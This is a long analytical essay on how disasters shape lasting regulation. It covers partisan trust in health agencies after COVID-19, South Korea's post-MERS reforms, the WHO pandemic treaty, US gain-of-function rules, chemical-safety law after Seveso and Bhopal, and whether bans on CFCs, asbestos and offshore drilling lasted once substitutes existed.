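Early in the pandemic, Republicans trusted the CDC about as much as Democrats did. In KFF's April 2020 poll, 90% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats trusted it at least a fair amount for information on the coronavirus. By September, those figures had fallen to 60% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats.

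Trust in scientists followed a similar course in Pew Research Center surveys. Between April 2020 and October 2024, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% to 66%, while the share of Democrats fell from 91% to 88%. The 2024 share for Republicans was slightly above its low in 2023.

More recently, Democrats have lost trust in the CDC. The share of all adults who trusted it for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026, according to KFF. In the last few months of that period, when the agency was already under Kennedy, most of the fall was among Democrats. Many people apparently judge a health agency partly by who runs it, so a change of president could restore one party's trust without restoring the other's.

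### Which explanation fits?

**COVID-19 restrictions burdened everyone.** Unlike bank rules, which fall on banks, lockdowns closed schools, churches and restaurants, so opponents did not need to persuade the public that the rules affected them. Airport searches also burden the public, yet they have grown since 2001. The difference is probably the size of the burden, since a search takes a few minutes and a closure order can put someone out of business. The evidence from the states is mixed. Iowa and South Dakota never issued stay-at-home orders, and they were the only states where legislators introduced no bills in 2021 to limit the executive's emergency authority, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research. But North Dakota, which also had no stay-at-home order, did pass limits.

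The length of the emergency explains the timing of state laws limiting public-health authority well. Many legislatures had finished their 2020 sessions by the time they understood how long the emergency would last. Governors kept renewing their orders, and the 2021 sessions gave legislators their first good chance to object. The emergency's length also explains why some Democrats supported limits. New York's Democratic legislature curtailed Governor Andrew Cuomo's pandemic powers in March 2021, though he was also facing scandals over nursing-home deaths and sexual harassment.

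**Expert error.** Federal officials discouraged the public from wearing masks until April 2020, then recommended them. In May 2021 the CDC told vaccinated people they could go without masks indoors, and two months later it told many of them to wear masks again. New evidence justified some of these changes, but officials had often sounded more certain than they should have. Errors like these must have reduced trust somewhat, but they cannot by themselves explain the gap between the parties, because Democrats heard the same advice.

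**Partisanship.** Democrats already had more confidence in scientists than Republicans did before the pandemic. In 2019, Pew found that 43% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in them. Most governors in both parties still issued stay-at-home orders early on. *Following the Science?*, a study of those orders, reports that 42 of the 50 governors issued one within 19 days, including all 24 Democrats and 18 of the 26 Republicans. The partisan split widened over the following months, before most of the new laws passed. Republicans controlled the legislature in most of the states that adopted limits.

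Nobody has established whether the virus spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. The dispute probably deepened some people's suspicion of health officials, but most of the state limits passed in 2021 and early 2022, before the public learned in 2023 that the Energy Department considered a laboratory leak more likely. Those laws dealt with closures, masks and vaccines, which would have been just as unpopular if everyone had agreed on where the virus came from.

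Partisanship best predicts which states limited public-health authority. But without long restrictions on ordinary life, legislators would have had little reason to reconsider health officers' powers, which had attracted hardly any attention for decades.

### South Korea gave its officials more power and kept it

In 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, to South Korea. It infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The government refused to name the hospitals for more than two weeks, which angered the public and probably led more people to visit them.

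The reforms that followed expanded the state's powers but also required it to disclose more. Parliament let officials trace contacts using phone locations and card payments, and required them to publish where patients had been. The government also raised the rank of the disease-control agency's head. From 2016, regulators could authorise a new diagnostic test in an emergency before full approval.

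These powers remained in place after a change of president in 2017 and were available when COVID-19 arrived. Regulators authorised the first test on 4 February 2020, 15 days after the country's first confirmed case. South Korea relied heavily on testing and tracing and never ordered a national lockdown. By the end of 2021 it had recorded about 110 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with about 2,500 in the United States. In September 2020 the government made the disease-control agency more independent.

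South Koreans objected to some measures. In March 2020 the national human rights commission warned that published details about patients could identify them, and health officials then told local governments to release less information. In January 2022 courts suspended parts of a scheme that required proof of vaccination to enter many public places, and the government dropped the scheme that March. These changes narrowed particular measures but left the main powers in place.

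The contrast with the United States has several possible causes. In 2015 South Koreans blamed their government for doing too little and hiding information, while many Americans in 2021 thought theirs had done too much. MERS was also over within months, so parliament could write new powers without people having to live under them for a year. When officials did use those powers, testing and tracing partly replaced closures, which made the burden lighter. We cannot separate these causes using one country, but South Korea shows that an epidemic need not weaken health authority.

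### The Pandemic Agreement is still waiting for its annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) has changed international law in two ways since the pandemic, but only one change has taken effect. In June 2024 its member countries revised the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The revision, which came into force in September 2025, created a "pandemic emergency" alert level and required each country to name an authority to carry out the rules. Governments did not have to ratify it, because changes to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the revision in July 2025.

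WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. It expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccination. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that use them would provide some of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic production available to the WHO under the agreement, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries want binding contracts so that they get vaccines in return for their samples. Richer countries want to allow anonymous use of the sequences, which would make such contracts hard to enforce, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus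 among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

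The two treaties that followed Chernobyl took only five months, but they were much less demanding than the annex, which would decide who gets scarce vaccines in an emergency. Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The country therefore has no part in the agreement, which adds to the difficulty because it is home to many of the largest drug companies.

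### Five policies on risky research in twelve years

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. Scientists use it to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one.

The United States began restricting experiments that could make viruses more dangerous before COVID-19. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Later presidents have also relied on funding rules to restrict this research.

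| Policy | Adopted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause | October 2014 | Ended in December 2017 |
| Case-by-case review of grants | December 2017 | Covered only a handful of projects; replaced in 2025 |
| Wider review of risky research | May 2024 | Took effect in May 2025, a day after Trump ordered a replacement |
| Suspension of dangerous research | May 2025 | Continues until agencies have the new system ready |
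| Ban on federal funding | July 2026 | Agencies' guidance was due in mid-November |

The May 2025 order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they took more than 14 months. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, suspended 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research attacked the list of suspended experiments because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

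*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is the strictest of the five. It bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or one that resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board reviews borderline proposals. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

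The policy leaves most privately funded research outside the ban, and according to a footnote, stopping all of it will require a new law. The policy also allows purely computational work, such as designing a pathogen on a computer, unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concern is involved. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad definitions will block research needed to fight outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

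### Why did the laboratory theory produce so little law?

The obvious explanation is uncertainty about the virus's origin. Legislators usually write rules to prevent a repeat of an accident, but nobody can say which rule would have prevented the pandemic. If the virus did escape from a laboratory, that laboratory was in China, where Congress could cut off American funding but could not inspect laboratories.

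Yet members of both parties have backed a bill without agreeing on the pandemic's origin. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create a board to oversee dangerous government-funded research. A Senate committee approved it by 8–1 in the last Congress and by 11–2 in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The full Senate never voted on the first version. It had not voted on the second by May 2026, according to the bill tracker in AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*. At this stage, limited Senate time is a more likely obstacle than doubt about where the virus came from.

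Universities have also resisted. In 2023 Wisconsin Republicans proposed a state ban, with support from some public-health scientists. Wisconsin Watch (2023) reported that the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which has carried out some of the most controversial experiments on flu viruses, argued that the bill would block research on curing and preventing disease. The bill did not become law. Florida adopted a ban that year. Governor Ron DeSantis signed it together with limits on vaccine requirements, and the Florida Governor's Office's *Permanent Protections for Floridians from the “Biomedical Security State”* (2023) presented the package as protection from overbearing health authorities. Florida had no laboratory as prominent in this field as Wisconsin's, so its ban probably stopped less research than Wisconsin's would have.

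The most important reason may be that presidents can easily act through grants. A president can satisfy supporters with a funding rule in one day, which takes pressure off Congress, and the next president can withdraw it just as quickly. The July 2026 ban is therefore vulnerable, especially since most of the pressure for it has come from Republicans.

Rules attached to grants can last, however. NIH's 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering, issued after scientists asked for caution, have survived for 50 years under presidents of both parties without a statute of their own. Most researchers accepted them from early on, and NIH loosened them considerably within a few years as experience showed that most of the work was safe. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, 2026).

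## What became of the chemical-safety laws passed after Seveso and Bhopal?

European governments have repeatedly tightened the chemical-plant rules they adopted after an accident at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. The United States responded to a much deadlier accident at Bhopal, India, in 1984 by making companies publish how much pollution they release, and that requirement has survived for 40 years. The United States also made companies guard against explosions and leaks, but since 2017 each new administration has tried to rewrite those rules. India passed strict laws but has enforced them poorly.

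### The two accidents

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Nobody died at the time, but thousands of animals did, and about 200 people, mostly children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. The company took more than a week to confirm that the cloud contained dioxin, so families in the worst-affected area went on living there for about two weeks.

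On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal. About 40 tonnes of gas escaped over crowded neighbourhoods. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the flare that might have burned some of the gas was out of service. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000. Union Carbide settled India's claims for $470 million in 1989.

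### Europe tightened its rules after accident upon accident

In 1982 the European Community, now the European Union, adopted the first Seveso directive, which member countries had to write into their own legislation. It required companies to identify the dangers of their plants, prepare for accidents and tell people living nearby what to do if one happened.

| Year | Accidents behind the change | Main change |
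|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Flixborough, England (1974); Seveso | First directive |
| 1987 | Bhopal | Lower thresholds for some toxic chemicals |
| 1988 | Warehouse fire near Basel that polluted the Rhine (1986) | Wider coverage of storage |
| 1996 | Bhopal; gas explosions in Mexico City (1984) | Second directive: safety management, regular inspections, and distance between plants and homes |
| 2003 | Cyanide spill at Baia Mare, Romania (2000); explosions at Enschede (2000) and Toulouse (2001) | Coverage of some mining operations; stricter rules on fireworks and ammonium nitrate |
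| 2012 | No single accident | Third directive: new chemical classification, more public information, stricter inspections |

The directive now covers about 12,000 sites, and a site's duties depend on which dangerous substances it holds and how much of each. A company holding 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. For methyl isocyanate the stricter duties start at 150 kilograms, less than 1/250 of the amount that escaped at Bhopal.

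A company cannot avoid the rules by keeping several similar substances just below their individual thresholds. It must divide each quantity by its threshold and add up the fractions, and the directive applies if they total at least 1. For example, a plant with 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10 tonnes) and 25 tonnes of another toxic chemical (threshold 50 tonnes) has a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it must comply.

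The growth of the directives does not prove that they prevent accidents. The Toulouse fertiliser factory was already subject to the second directive when it exploded and killed 31 people, many of them outside the plant. Suburbs had grown up around the factory long before there were rules on the distance between hazardous plants and homes, and those rules mostly govern new development.

### The American law that made pollution public

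Bhopal alarmed Americans partly because Union Carbide also made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical there sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The act required local emergency plans and created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of pollution from individual plants.

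A plant must report to the inventory if it belongs to a listed industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold is 10,000 pounds if the plant uses the chemical in other ways, and much lower for substances such as mercury that build up in the body. The plant reports how much it released into air, water and land and how much it sent elsewhere as waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures under the plant's name. The list of chemicals has grown from about 300 to about 800.

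The law works through the people who read the published figures, since it does not limit what a plant may release. The first figures, published in June 1989, gave local reporters a ranking of the polluters in their area, and from 1998 a website called Scorecard let anyone look up nearby plants. State regulators, investors and researchers also came to rely on the data. Some companies acted before the first figures were published. In 1988, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%.

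### Did publication reduce pollution?

In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton studied how share prices moved when the EPA published the first inventory figures. He estimated the return each company's shares would normally have earned, given how the whole market moved, and compared it with the actual return. He reported that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the first day. Because the EPA published every company's figures on the same date, other news about heavy industry that day could have affected the result.

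In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. That fits the idea that investors pressured managers, though a company with unusually bad figures in the first year might have moved closer to the average anyway.

Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. The true decline was probably smaller, because companies estimate their own releases and some changed their methods. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared companies' reports with readings from air monitors. The readings did not show the large reductions that companies had reported for lead and nitric acid.

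A plant can also disappear from the data by cutting its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold. Suppose it uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its releases might fall by about 6%, but its reported releases fall to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

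The effect of switching to other chemicals is harder to measure, because a company that replaces a listed solvent with an unlisted one reports less pollution whether or not the new solvent is safer. Other laws also contributed to the decline in reported pollution, including the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Publication probably reduced pollution, but the inventory's totals overstate the reduction.

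### Congress restored the reports that the EPA had cut

In December 2006 the EPA let more plants use a short form that names a chemical but gives no quantities. The limit for using the form had been 500 pounds of waste a year. For most chemicals it rose to 5,000 pounds, of which plants could release up to 2,000 into the environment. The EPA had also proposed collecting reports only every other year, but dropped the proposal after receiving more than 100,000 comments, most of them hostile.

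The GAO estimated that under the looser rule the public could lose the details in about 22,000 of 90,000 reports, while the average plant would save less than $900 a year. Even the Republican House had voted to block the rule in May 2006. Twelve states sued in 2007, and in March 2009 a Democratic Congress restored the old limits through a spending law that President Obama signed. By then the looser rule had affected two years of data.

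### The prevention rules keep changing before companies have to comply

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to make companies prevent major chemical accidents. Under the resulting Risk Management Program, about 12,000 sites must assess what could go wrong, take precautions and plan for emergencies. The basic program, adopted in 1996, has lasted, and the dispute since 2017 has been over additional duties.

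The Obama administration began the overhaul after a fertiliser depot exploded at West, Texas, in April 2013, killing 15 people. The EPA's January 2017 rule required some plants to study safer technologies. It also required independent audits and deeper investigations after accidents. The Trump administration delayed the rule, then removed most of the new duties in December 2019. It could cite federal investigators' finding that someone had started the West fire deliberately, though others disputed this. The Biden administration restored and expanded many of the duties in March 2024.

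After Trump returned to office in 2025, the EPA reopened the rule again. Its proposal of 24 February, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change the provisions on safer technology, among others. The law firm Spencer Fane counted 14 areas of change in the proposal (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). In August, the firm expected a final rule later in the year. Until the EPA issues one, the 2024 rule remains law.

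However, it has less practical force than its legal status suggests. Many of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), and companies have until May 2027 to meet most of the requirements added in 2024. The EPA has therefore repeatedly rewritten duties that many plants have never had to perform. The agency also has about 20% fewer staff than it did under Biden, according to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), so any version of the requirements will be harder to enforce.

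None of the three rules added ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded at West, to the programme's list. European legislators tightened their limits on it two years after Toulouse. But the American programme is stricter on chlorine, which it covers from 2,500 pounds, about a ninth of the European threshold.

Requirements to plan for chemical spills into water have taken even longer to put into effect. Congress ordered such plans in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but the EPA did not write the rule for hazardous chemicals until 2024. In October 2026 it postponed the main deadline for companies' first plans from June 2027 to June 2030, 40 years after Congress ordered them (National Law Review, *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements*, 2026).

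### The Chemical Safety Board has money but few members

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the same 1990 law and modelled it on the NTSB, which investigates air crashes. The board looks for the causes of chemical accidents but cannot issue fines or rules. It has made more than 1,000 recommendations with fewer than 50 employees, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The White House says the board duplicates other agencies' work. But those agencies mainly check whether a company broke existing rules, while the board can also examine problems that no rule covers.

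By January 2026, Trump had asked Congress to abolish the U.S. Chemical Safety Board in five budgets, and Congress had refused each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). He tried again for the 2027 budget year, and House appropriators were considering cutting the board's funding from about $14 million to $8.2 million. On 26 May, a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026) reported that the local representative, who sat on the House Appropriations Committee, promised to fight for the board's funding. Within days the committee restored the full $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

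Congress had not settled the final amount by mid-November. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had just published its own bill.

The board is also short of members, which money will not fix. In January it had only two of its five members, too few for a quorum, and both members' terms end in February 2027. If nobody replaces them, Congress will be funding investigators for a board with no members.

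The board also has trouble when a company ignores it. In October 2026 Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* (2026) reported that the owner of a plant where an explosion killed a worker in 2021 had gone almost three years without responding to five recommendations from the board. The owner had meanwhile pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion.

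### India wrote strict laws without enough inspectors

India passed a broad Environment (Protection) Act in 1986 and added a chapter on hazardous processes to its Factories Act in 1987. Rules issued in 1989 resembled the Seveso directive, with threshold quantities, safety reports and emergency plans. After a gas leak in Delhi in 1985, the Supreme Court went further than most foreign courts and held that a company running a hazardous business must compensate victims even if it took every precaution.

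Enforcement has been much weaker. Official figures suggest that inspectors visited about 63% of registered factories in 1986 but only about 18% in 2008. Inflation weakened another law, the Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991, which promised quick payments to accident victims. The Act set the payment for a death at 25,000 rupees, and that amount stayed the same for decades while prices rose several times over.

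In May 2020 styrene gas escaped from the LG Polymers plant in Visakhapatnam and killed 12 people. A year earlier the company had admitted to the authorities that it lacked a valid environmental clearance, which the law required, but officials did not stop the plant from operating. This one case cannot show how well India enforces its laws elsewhere, and a country that has industrialised so quickly would have more accidents even with good inspectors.

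### Why disclosure was steadier than prevention

Both American programmes had organised supporters. Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'* reports that members of the steelworkers' union rallied in Washington in March 2026 to defend the 2024 prevention rule. A lack of supporters therefore cannot explain why that rule is in danger.

Cost is a better explanation. The EPA estimated that its 2006 changes to the inventory would save companies about $6 million a year, compared with about $240 million for its 2026 changes to the prevention rules. Companies had much more to gain from fighting the prevention rules. The inventory's users also lose data as soon as a report disappears, whereas people living near a plant may never find out that it skipped a safety study.

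Timing also helped the inventory. It had been publishing data for 17 years when the EPA weakened it, and a new president was willing to sign a bill restoring it. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill to protect the prevention rules.

Disclosure requirements do not always last. Companies' accident plans include estimates of how far a toxic cloud could spread, and in 1999 Congress restricted access to these worst-case estimates because terrorists might use them. After the attacks of 2001, the EPA took the rest of the plans off its website. In September 2025, the agency proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting, which had begun in 2010. People can defend a disclosure law only if they can see the data, and even then the law may not survive if its subject divides the parties as climate change does.

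### Why the European directives grew

Serious accidents kept happening in different European countries, and each exposed a gap that legislators could close by adding an activity to the law or lowering a threshold quantity. The explosion in West, Texas, gave American regulators the same opportunity, but having a list of substances to amend did not ensure stricter rules.

The European Union's lawmaking process probably mattered more. A new American president can order the EPA to rewrite a rule, but weakening a directive normally requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments. An election in one country rarely changes all of these at once. Common rules also appeal to companies in countries that would regulate strictly anyway, because their competitors elsewhere in Europe must meet the same minimum standards.

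## Does restraint last longer when a technology is easy to replace?

Governments let chemical plants keep running after Seveso and Bhopal because modern economies cannot do without chlorine or fertiliser. But they did ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer, and that ban has lasted about 30 years. One explanation is that manufacturers could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost. In other industries too, bans have tended to last longer when the technology had a good substitute, but the same is not true of safety conditions.

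### The hypothesis as an inequality

Let H be the harm that people believe a ban prevents each year, V the yearly value of the banned technology, and S the yearly value of its best substitute. The ban then costs V − S a year, and the hypothesis is that it survives as long as:

H > V − S

In a hypothetical example, a technology is worth $10 billion a year and its best substitute $7 billion, so a ban costs $3 billion a year. Just after an accident, people value the avoided harm at $5 billion a year, more than the ban costs, so the ban holds. If fear fades and that value falls by 10% a year, it drops below $3 billion after five years, and the ban is no longer worth its cost. Rising demand could have the same effect even if nobody became less afraid. If the technology's value grew to $14 billion and the substitute's only to $8 billion, the ban would cost $6 billion. If the substitute were worth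 $9 billion from the start, the ban would cost only $1 billion, and the value of the avoided harm would take 16 years to fall below that at the same rate.

H is hard to observe because it measures what people believe, so anyone can explain a repeal afterwards by saying that fear must have faded. A fair test has to start from V and S, which researchers can estimate from prices and sales. The inequality also ignores who bears the cost. By Olson's reasoning about small groups, a ban is more vulnerable if ten companies lose $3 billion than if the same loss is spread over every household.

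### DuPont changed sides when a ban could make it money

In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, then common in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company fought early restrictions, warning that related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

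DuPont lost the argument over aerosols, which had cheap substitutes such as pump sprays, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It said it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years, given the "necessary incentives".

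Regulation gave DuPont an incentive to switch to CFC substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe show that CFCs had become a poor business because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but few customers would pay that unless a ban took CFCs off the market. Most could afford the higher price, since CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

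Profit cannot be the whole explanation, because the substitutes were also expensive when DuPont abandoned them. By 1986 the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and DuPont feared strict American rules that its European rivals would escape. It still moved reluctantly, and Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, says it campaigned against effective controls even after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

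The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their CFC use. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out and added other chemicals. The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

The exemptions fit the hypothesis well. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after refrigerator makers had stopped, and American strawberry growers received exemptions to use methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, for more than a decade after the 2005 deadline. DuPont says the treaty still allows CFCs as processing aids in manufacturing where they have no suitable substitute.

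### The treaty helped to create the substitutes

In 1987, substitutes for CFCs were ready for aerosols but not for refrigeration, although people often credit the Montreal Protocol's success to ready substitutes. In 1988 DuPont and its main American competitor expected safety tests on their leading candidates to take at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had recently found a promising solvent to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. The company warned that if alternatives came late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

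In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested whether the Montreal Protocol itself encouraged research on CFC substitutes. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 leading substitutes, and compared the counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Mentions of the substitutes were low and flat before the treaty was signed in 1987. Afterward, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weighted the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

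The number of patents climbed steadily over several years. Dugoua argues that there would instead have been a single burst in 1987 or 1988 if companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. She cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the science, because the strongest evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole arrived within months of the signing. But both would have encouraged research by convincing companies that CFCs had no future.

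The hypothesis that restraint lasts longer when a technology is easy to replace is hard to test, mainly because a ban can itself give companies a reason to improve the substitute. A researcher who looks 20 years later will find a lasting ban and a good substitute, and may conclude that the ban lasted because the substitute was good, overlooking the ban's role in improving it.

### Airships disappeared without a ban

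The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people. It used flammable hydrogen because the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium. The Zeppelin company stopped carrying paying passengers in hydrogen airships, and the American government refused to sell it helium after Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

Airships were already about to lose their main advantage. In 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in flying boats, which could reach Europe in little more than a day. The Hindenburg had needed at least two. Aeroplanes also crashed often in the 1930s, but passengers and governments had much more to lose by giving them up.

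The Hindenburg disaster is poor evidence about how long restraint lasts, although people sometimes cite it as proof that one disaster can end a technology. After 1939 few companies wanted to run passenger airships, so governments had no need to stop them. When a substitute is better than the original, the original would disappear even if nobody feared it.

### A court overturned the American asbestos ban

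Asbestos killed people through lung disease and cancer that often appeared decades after exposure, so no single accident led to its regulation. In July 1989 the EPA ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products over about seven years. In October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the order because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk, as the law then required.

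The court made a calculation similar to the one in the inequality. By the EPA's figures, the whole ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, and cost between $450 million and $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life. For asbestos pipe alone, though, the court put the cost at $43 million to $76 million per life. The average for a whole material can therefore combine uses that are cheap to replace with others that are very expensive. The court also criticised the agency for paying too little attention to the dangers of the substitutes, including the possibility that cars with asbestos-free brakes would have more accidents.

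The court left the ban in place for products that manufacturers had already stopped making. These products were the easiest to give up, but banning them restrained hardly anyone.

American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 35,000 in 1991 and a few hundred by the early 2020s, as victims sued manufacturers and companies switched to other materials. In 2016 Congress removed the requirement that had blocked the EPA, and in March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. By then the main users were eight chlorine plants, and the EPA gave them at least five years to convert. In June 2025 the agency told a court that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan a month later.

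Good substitutes did not save the 1989 asbestos ban, but they left fewer companies with a reason to fight the next one. The European Union's ban, which took full effect in 2005, also made its main exception for existing chlorine plants.

### Oil drilling resumed within months, but double hulls stayed

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Obama administration stopped deepwater exploration in the Gulf of Mexico at the end of May. At the time, the Gulf produced more than a quarter of American crude oil, and no other fuel could quickly replace oil in cars and lorries. The administration lifted the moratorium on 12 October, about seven weeks before it was due to end.

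The moratorium was always meant to be temporary, so its short duration is weak evidence for the hypothesis. An older ban on new offshore oil leases is a better test. Congress imposed it in the early 1980s off parts of the coast, where memories of a 1969 spill near Santa Barbara, California, were still strong, and later extended it to most of the coast outside the central and western Gulf. Congress renewed the ban every year through two decades of mostly cheap oil, then let it lapse in September 2008, two months after oil reached $147 a barrel. As in the invented example's case of rising demand, drilling had become more valuable, and nothing suggests that people had become less afraid of spills.

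Oil tankers, by contrast, could be made safer without stopping oil shipments. AI Impacts lists double hulls among the results of the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have a second layer of steel around the cargo and older single-hulled ships to leave service by 2015. The rule made tankers perhaps 10% to 20% more expensive to build. Most other countries adopted a similar standard from 1992. One later study estimated that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill in a tanker accident by 62%.

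The same act also limited use by closing Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez had run aground, to ships that had recently spilled more than a million gallons of oil. In practice, this kept out the Exxon Valdez, whose owner sued to bring it back and lost on appeal in 2002. Alaskan oil was valuable, but the ban cost the country almost nothing because any other suitable tanker could carry the oil.

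Conditions on offshore drilling have been less stable than the double-hull rule. In 2016 the Obama administration tightened standards for the equipment that seals a well during a blowout. The Trump administration loosened them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. Oil was equally hard to replace in both cases, so that cannot explain the difference. Sunk costs may explain it, since shipowners pay for a double hull only once, while drilling companies pay for tests and inspections on every well.

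### Drug companies live with strict conditions

Medicine is about as hard to replace as any industry, and it has operated under some of the strictest rules for more than 60 years. Before 1962, an American company could usually sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. After thalidomide, Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

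Critics said the 1962 law did more harm than good. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Others replied that the decline had begun before the law passed. In the late 1980s AIDS patients protested that they were dying while the FDA waited for evidence. The agency kept the requirement for approval but sped up reviews, and from 1992 it let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit if they completed the trials afterwards.

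Companies have reasons to accept that requirement. FDA approval helps persuade doctors to prescribe a drug and insurers to pay for it, and the cost of trials keeps out weaker competitors.

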